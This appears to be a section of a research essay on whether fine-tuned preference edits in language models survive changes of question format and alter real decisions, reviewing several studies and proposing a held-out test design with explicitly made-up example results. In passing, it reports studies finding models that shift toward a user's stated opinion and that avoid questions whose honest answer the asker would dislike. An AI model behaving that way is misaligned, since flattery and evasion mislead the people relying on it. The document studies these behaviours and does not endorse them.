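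After fine-tuning, the variance of the answers fell by about 15 to 33 per cent, and the researchers conclude that fine-tuning makes such questionnaires more reliable. But no model reproduced more than 3 of the 32 profiles in full, and guessing would reproduce one on average. Gemma 7B matched three before fine-tuning and two or fewer afterwards.

Even the claim about steadiness is doubtful. The paper describes calculating the variance across the 32 personality types, separately for each answer format. A model that plays 32 personalities well should give widely varying answers, so a lower variance could mean it had become worse at telling them apart. Measuring steadiness across formats would require comparing the same personality's answers to the same item in all three.

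All three formats also list agreement first, so a model that always picked the first answer would give consistent results across them without having any personality. *The Personality Illusion* raises a broader doubt. It finds that instruction tuning stabilises the traits models report, but that those traits don't reliably predict behaviour.

Tests of a preference edit should measure steadiness across formats separately from the direction of the preference change. A model that rates every outcome 4 is steady, but its edit effect is zero. The sham edit should train on the same mixture of formats as the real one. If both edits make the model equally steady, training on those formats explains the steadiness.

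### A split for an edit trained on forced choices

The developer can keep the benefits of varied training by reserving whole families of formats for the final test. Holding out a few paraphrases isn't enough, because they differ so little from the ones in training. Holding out a question type closely related to the trained one isn't enough either, since forced choices and predictions of a choice gave almost identical rankings in Hung's study.

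For a parrot edit trained on forced choices, the split could look like this:

| Set | Formats | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Forced choices in both orders, with four pairs of labels and 20 wordings | Fine-tuning the real and sham edits |
| Development | Forced choices with K and R, five new wordings and reworded outcomes | Choosing the checkpoint and training settings |
| Reserved | All rating scales, including reversed and negated ones; all free text, including replies that only name an outcome | One final test |

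Before training, the developer can run the original model on the reserved formats to check whether it understands the questions and to measure how large its untargeted preferences are in each format. The formats can still be used to test the trained model, because the original model has never been edited. The reserved free-text questions should come in several wordings, because *POSIX* found that paraphrasing was usually the change that mattered most for open-ended prompts, while changing the template mattered most for multiple choice.

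The developer then writes down the pass rule before testing either fine-tuned model on the reserved set. The rule uses the corrected retention ratio, in which the different units of ratings and choices cancel. For ratings, the score is the parrot's rating minus the kayak's, averaged over ordinary and reversed numbers.

A reasonable rule might be that an edit passes a family if the whole 95 per cent interval for its corrected ratio is above 30 per cent and fails if the whole interval is below; otherwise, the result is inconclusive. All three models must also pass the obvious items. To pass overall, the edit must pass both families. The 30 per cent threshold is a judgement, and the developer can base it on how much individual untargeted preferences shrank in the original model.

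Here are some made-up results:

| Formats | Edit effect | Untargeted gap | Corrected retention | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 2.0 | 4.0 | | |
| Development | 1.8 | 3.8 | 95% | 80 to 110% |
| Ratings | 0.6 points | 2.0 points | 60% | 38 to 82% |
| Free text | 0.2 | 2.5 | 16% | 5 to 27% |

The 95 per cent on the development formats can't count as a pass because the developer used those formats in choosing the checkpoint. The model passes on ratings, and a habit of picking the parrot from a list of outcomes wouldn't explain that result. It fails on free text, so the edit fails overall, and the developer should report both results. The free-text failure alone doesn't prove that the rest of the effect was an artifact.

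The developer would naturally respond by adding free text to the training data. That may well improve the edit, but free text would then be a trained format, so a later ratio of 90 per cent on it would no longer count as held-out evidence. The developer would need a new family of formats for the next final test, such as ranking five outcomes at once or stating how many kayaks are worth one parrot.

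If the finished model has to train on every available format family, the developer can still test the method by training several trial models, each with a different family left out, and testing each one on the family it missed. If the preference change holds up well in every trial, that would suggest that this kind of training usually carries over to new formats, although it wouldn't directly test the finished model.

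## Whether edits that survive format changes also alter decisions

A model fine-tuned to prefer a parrot to a kayak may choose the parrot in every question format but still order the kayak when a user gives it $300 for a birthday present. No published study seems to have tested the same edit on both altered question formats and a task of this kind. Nie and colleagues did the second kind of test, measuring how their survey-trained edits affected moral judgements and behaviour in a game.

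### Ratings trained down to 1

Their ten values come from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. They edited Falcon3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B separately for each value to set ratings of that value to 1. On descriptions left out of training, ratings of the target value fell by an average of 2.26 points in Falcon3, 2.39 in Llama and 2.57 in Qwen3. Ratings of the other values moved by 0.31, 0.56 and 0.18 points.

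The new descriptions used the same family of question templates as the training items, so the test covered new items but not a new format. In the template printed in the paper, the scale runs from 1 for a statement that hardly ever motivates the model to 6 for one that consistently does, and the study reports no test with the numbers reversed. The drop could therefore mean that the model values achievement less, or that it learned to answer 1 whenever a statement sounds like achievement. Reversing the scale would have distinguished these explanations, because only a model that had learned the number would still answer 1.

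### Verdicts without numbers

The main test outside the survey used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The model could judge the writer wrong, not wrong, or "neutral". GPT-4o had labelled each post with the value at stake and the verdicts expected from people who care a lot or a little about that value. In one post, the writer has just got out of debt and refuses to lend a friend a large sum. Someone who puts security first would side with the writer, while someone who cares little about it would side with the friend.

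Nie and colleagues scored how far each edit moved the probabilities towards the second kind of verdict:

$$\text{gain} = \Delta p_{\text{low}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta p_{\text{other}} - \Delta p_{\text{high}}$$

Each $\Delta p$ is the edited model's probability minus the sham edit's. "Low" and "high" are the verdicts that go with weak and strong commitment, and "other" is the remaining verdict. Moving 10 points of probability directly from the high verdict to the low one gives a gain of 20 per cent, so the figures are about twice as large as the probability shifts.

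The average gains were 5.08 per cent for Falcon3, 10.58 for Llama and 18.50 for Qwen3, or roughly 2.5, 5 and 9 points of probability. Qwen3's average would be about 9.5 per cent without its security edit, which gained 60.66 per cent. Five values (self-direction, achievement, security, benevolence and universalism) showed significant gains in all three models.

A learned habit of replying 1 can't explain this, because the prompt has no scale, none of the answers is a number, and the researchers measured the result from the probability of the verdict. The sham edit also included just as much training in giving ratings. Training in the other direction further supports the case. When the researchers trained target values to 6 instead of 1, verdicts in Llama and Qwen3 moved the opposite way, by 3.61 and 2.11 per cent on average, though Falcon3 hardly changed. Most values had started with high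 ratings, which left less room to raise them.

The drop in ratings wasn't necessarily all due to a change in valuation. An edit could lower the valuation a little and also teach the model to give a particular number. Comparing scale points with probabilities of blame can't show how much each contributed to the drop.

One comparison in the study suggests that training on single digits need not have narrow effects. The researchers also used DPO to train the same models to prefer whole sentences opposing a value over sentences affirming it. The average gains were 1.13, −3.59 and 0.29 per cent, far below those from training on single-digit ratings. The two methods differ in more than answer type, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of format.

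### The conformity edits

Conformity ratings fell by 2.32 points in Falcon3, 1.88 in Llama and 3.13 in Qwen3, but the verdicts in all three moved slightly in the wrong direction, by 2.4 to 3.6 per cent. The drop in Qwen3 was larger than for the average value, so a developer who saw only the survey results would have considered it one of the better edits.

A reversed scale would have been most useful here. If the edited models had kept answering 1, the survey result would have been a format artifact, since the models had only learned a number, and their unchanged verdicts would have been no surprise. If they had switched to 6, the edit would have passed the format test. The models would have learned to say that conformity matters little under either numbering, but they would still have judged people much as before.

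Nie and colleagues blame the wording of the descriptions. Words such as "follow", "obey" and "rules" appear in 74.5 per cent of the conformity descriptions. When GPT-4o rewrote those descriptions around things a person actively does, the gain rose from −3.58 to 3.55 per cent in Falcon3, from −2.39 to 2.81 in Llama and from −3.04 to 2.03 in Qwen3. The rewrites towards restraint mentioned earlier lowered the gain most for universalism in Qwen3, from 14.55 to −11.76 per cent. The value and the target rating stayed the same throughout. So lowering a model's ratings of one set of sentences about universalism may affect how it judges quarrels differently from lowering its ratings of another set.

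The conformity result may also have arisen because training made the models harsher in general. In the loan post, caring less about security means blaming the writer. In a post about a broken rule, caring less about conformity would often mean blaming the rule-breaker less. An edit that made blame more likely everywhere would therefore show a gain on security and a loss on conformity. Falcon3's hedonism edit gives a small hint of something like this. It didn't lower the hedonism ratings, yet verdicts on the hedonism posts moved 8 per cent in the predicted direction, although there were only 20 posts.

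The rewriting results count against a simple version of this explanation, since harshness that came from training on 1s should have persisted when the wording changed. Running the security edit on the conformity posts would be a better check, but the published tables score each edit only on posts about its own value.

### A game with numbered actions

The researchers also tried two of the edits on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games in which the model chooses one action after another. The instructions tell it to complete as many achievements as possible and to maximise its points. The table gives the change in game score relative to the sham edit.

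| Value lowered | Falcon3 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | −9.55 | −3.08 | −7.30 |
| Power | −5.20 | −2.21 | +6.64 |

The model scored lower after the achievement edit, as one would expect if the edit weakened its preference for success, and the scores come from sequences of choices instead of a single verdict. But the model picks an action by replying with its number, counting from 0. If the edit left it with a bias towards answering 1, it would choose the second action on the list more often, which could also lower its scores.

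The power edit also trained towards 1, so it serves as a rough control. In Qwen3 the two edits moved the score in opposite directions, which a shared pull towards 1 can't explain. In Llama and Falcon3 both edits lowered the score, so that pull could account for much of the change. Shuffling the numbers assigned to the actions would separate this effect from a change in preference. The scores also lack error margins.

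The game is a poor test of the power edit itself. The survey descriptions of power are mostly about legitimate influence, wealth and recognition, while the game's annotations record power-seeking and harm to others. A model could value recognition less after the edit and still play just as ruthlessly.

### Promising a preferred outcome

Nie and colleagues looked for behavior that follows from a changed value. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman) instead tests whether a model works harder for an outcome it ranks highly. The study used seven unedited models, so it concerns preferences from ordinary training.

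After fitting each model's utilities from pairwise choices, the researchers gave it four writing tasks: essays, grant proposal abstracts, technical incident reports, and Chinese-to-English translations. Each task was a competition in which a sponsor would fund a stated outcome if the model's entry won, such as saving 1,000 people of a named nationality from terminal illness. Every comparison paired an entry written for an outcome in the top third of that model's own ranking with an entry for one in the bottom third. Three other language models judged each pair in both orders without seeing the outcomes.

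The high-utility entry won 51.2 per cent of 8,400 comparisons (interval 48.7 to 53.6), with ties excluded and models, tasks and types of outcome weighted equally. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage.

A null result like this could come from judges who can't tell good work from bad, so the researchers varied the prompts in other ways.

| Comparison | Win rate of the first |
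|---|---|
| High-utility outcome against low-utility outcome | 51.2% |
| Plea for effort against none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The judges could evidently see differences, and the models could produce them. Neither larger gaps in utility nor letting the models reason before writing essays helped. The models also had room to improve, because a plea for effort improved their work in 25 of the 28 combinations.

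The results for harmful outcomes matter most for preference edits because they show that what a model writes can depend on the consequence attached to it. The researchers chose causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid. That training may have directly linked the outcome to the model's conduct, whereas an edit trained only on questions about parrots contains no such link.

The null result is limited evidence. Many of the low-ranked outcomes were good ones, such as saving people of a less favoured nationality, and a model has reason to write well for those too. A commenter on *do llms have desires*, a forum post about the study, also pointed out that it is hard to tell a model in a realistic way that lives depend on its essay. Finally, the model could decide only how well to write, and a preference that doesn't affect effort could still determine which of two presents a model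 buys.

### Changing a self-description

Researchers have also changed how models describe themselves and then checked whether the models' behaviour changed. *The Personality Illusion* did this in 12 instruction-tuned models using persona prompts, which describe a character for the model to adopt. One persona was agreeable and another had strong self-control.

The behavioural test for agreeableness measured sycophancy. The model answered a moral dilemma, then saw it again with a user's contrary opinion, and the researchers recorded whether it shifted toward the user's view. They tested self-control with a card game in which the model decided how many of 32 cards to turn over when some carried a penalty.

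They then tried to predict from the results whether the prompt had included the persona. An increase of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that it had by between 37 and 81, depending on the persona's wording. The same increase in sycophancy multiplied the odds by at most 1.4. Risk-taking did not significantly predict the presence of the self-control persona.

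This closely resembles an edit that passes every format test and changes nothing else, but a prompt doesn't change the weights, and fine-tuning might have broader effects. The tests also assume that a trait affects models as it does people. Psychologists link agreeableness to going along with others, but a model could become kinder and still answer a moral dilemma the same way.

### Choosing work and then doing it

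The most relevant evidence on decisions with consequences comes from Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*. They gave 20 unedited models pairs of tasks, and each model had to begin the task it picked.

In one experiment, models chose between two versions of the same job, one twice as long as the other. Some jobs were tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically or converting temperatures, and others were creative, such as writing metaphors or crossword clues. When output lengths were equal across the two kinds of job, models generally chose the shorter version more often for tedious jobs, and the difference tended to be larger in more capable models. In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer, and they avoided questions whose honest answer the asker wouldn't welcome. The effect was 310 points on the Elo scale used in chess, equivalent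 to choosing the other question about 86 per cent of the time, all else being equal.

Models have consistent tendencies in what they choose to do, and Wang and colleagues argue that developers can't have intended all of them. But the researchers didn't ask the models for their opinions of the same tasks, so the study can't show whether stated preferences predict these choices.

Format also affected choices in these tasks, as it did in the hiring exercise of Khan and colleagues. The models named their choice on the first line, from two options marked A and B, before starting work. In the experiment with questions, six of the 20 models had a strong position bias, picking the same slot at least 76 per cent of the time when the options were equally attractive. Wang and colleagues randomised the order and estimated the bias separately. A developer who gave this test to an edited model would also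 have to change the labels. Otherwise, a habit of answering with the parrot's letter could carry over from the survey to the decision.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the comparison missing from Wang and colleagues' study. The researchers fitted preferences only to models' answers to elicitation questions, then used them to predict choices in the final round of games, when a player has no later moves to plan for. The predicted and actual choices differed most consistently in how much money the model itself ended up with. How the differences affected the partner's payoff and the environment depended on the game and the model.

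### When a task hides a preference

Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) give a reason not to dismiss an edit as an artifact just because it fails to change a decision. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, they measured how five frontier models ranked 72 entities to which a user might donate. The rankings hardly depended on the method, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.92 between scores from pairwise choices and direct rankings.

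When a user asked which of two entities to support, the models' advice closely followed those rankings, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. This is a fairly easy test because the request is close to the original question. Refusals are stronger evidence because nobody had asked the models to act on a preference, yet all five were more likely to decline to advise when they ranked the entities low.

The researchers then told the models that correct answers on a reading test would earn money for a particular entity. Two models did slightly better for entities they preferred, one did slightly worse, and two showed no relationship between preference and accuracy. In the model with the strongest relationship, accuracy ranged only from 88.9 to 89.5 per cent. On harder tasks that required tools, the researchers found no effect, though they had too few trials to detect a small one.

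The same preference therefore almost completely shaped the advice but barely affected test answers. Slama and colleagues suggest that training to be helpful may override the preference when a user needs a correct answer. They also consider that the rankings may be shallow associations with little effect on behaviour, and they can't tell from their data which explanation is right. Either way, a developer who had tested only reading accuracy would have missed a preference that was plain in the advice.

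A simple model of the birthday present shows how much the choice of task can matter. Suppose the log-odds of buying the parrot rather than the kayak are

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{parrot})}{P(\text{kayak})} = v + h$$

where $v$ is the difference in valuation and $h$ is everything else the task brings in, such as the user's instructions. Let an edit raise $v$ from 0 to 1.4. If $h$ is zero, the share of parrots rises from 50 to 80 per cent. If the user has mentioned a small flat and a cat, $h$ might be −6, and the share rises from 0.2 to 1 per cent. The valuation has carried over in full both times, but in 100 purchases of the second kind the developer would expect about one parrot, and might well see none.

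### Testing an edit on decisions

Wang and colleagues' tedious tasks would suit a test of an edited model. A developer could train a model to rate alphabetical sorting more highly, check the edit on the reserved question formats, and then offer the model a choice between sorting 20 words and sorting 40. The model with the sham edit would get the same choice. The developer should use list lengths that the sham-edited model chooses almost equally often. Each model should see the two lists in both orders, state its choice in words each time, and then sort the list it chose.

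The test also needs a condition that is known to have an effect, like the plea for effort in the writing competition. This could be a sentence saying that the user would prefer the longer list. If that sentence doesn't change the choice, the task is too insensitive for a null result to show that the edit has no effect on decisions.

A developer still could not tell from one edit whether format tests predict decisions. They would need perhaps 20 edits, including some that failed, with retention ratios from near zero to near 1, and a decision task for each edit.
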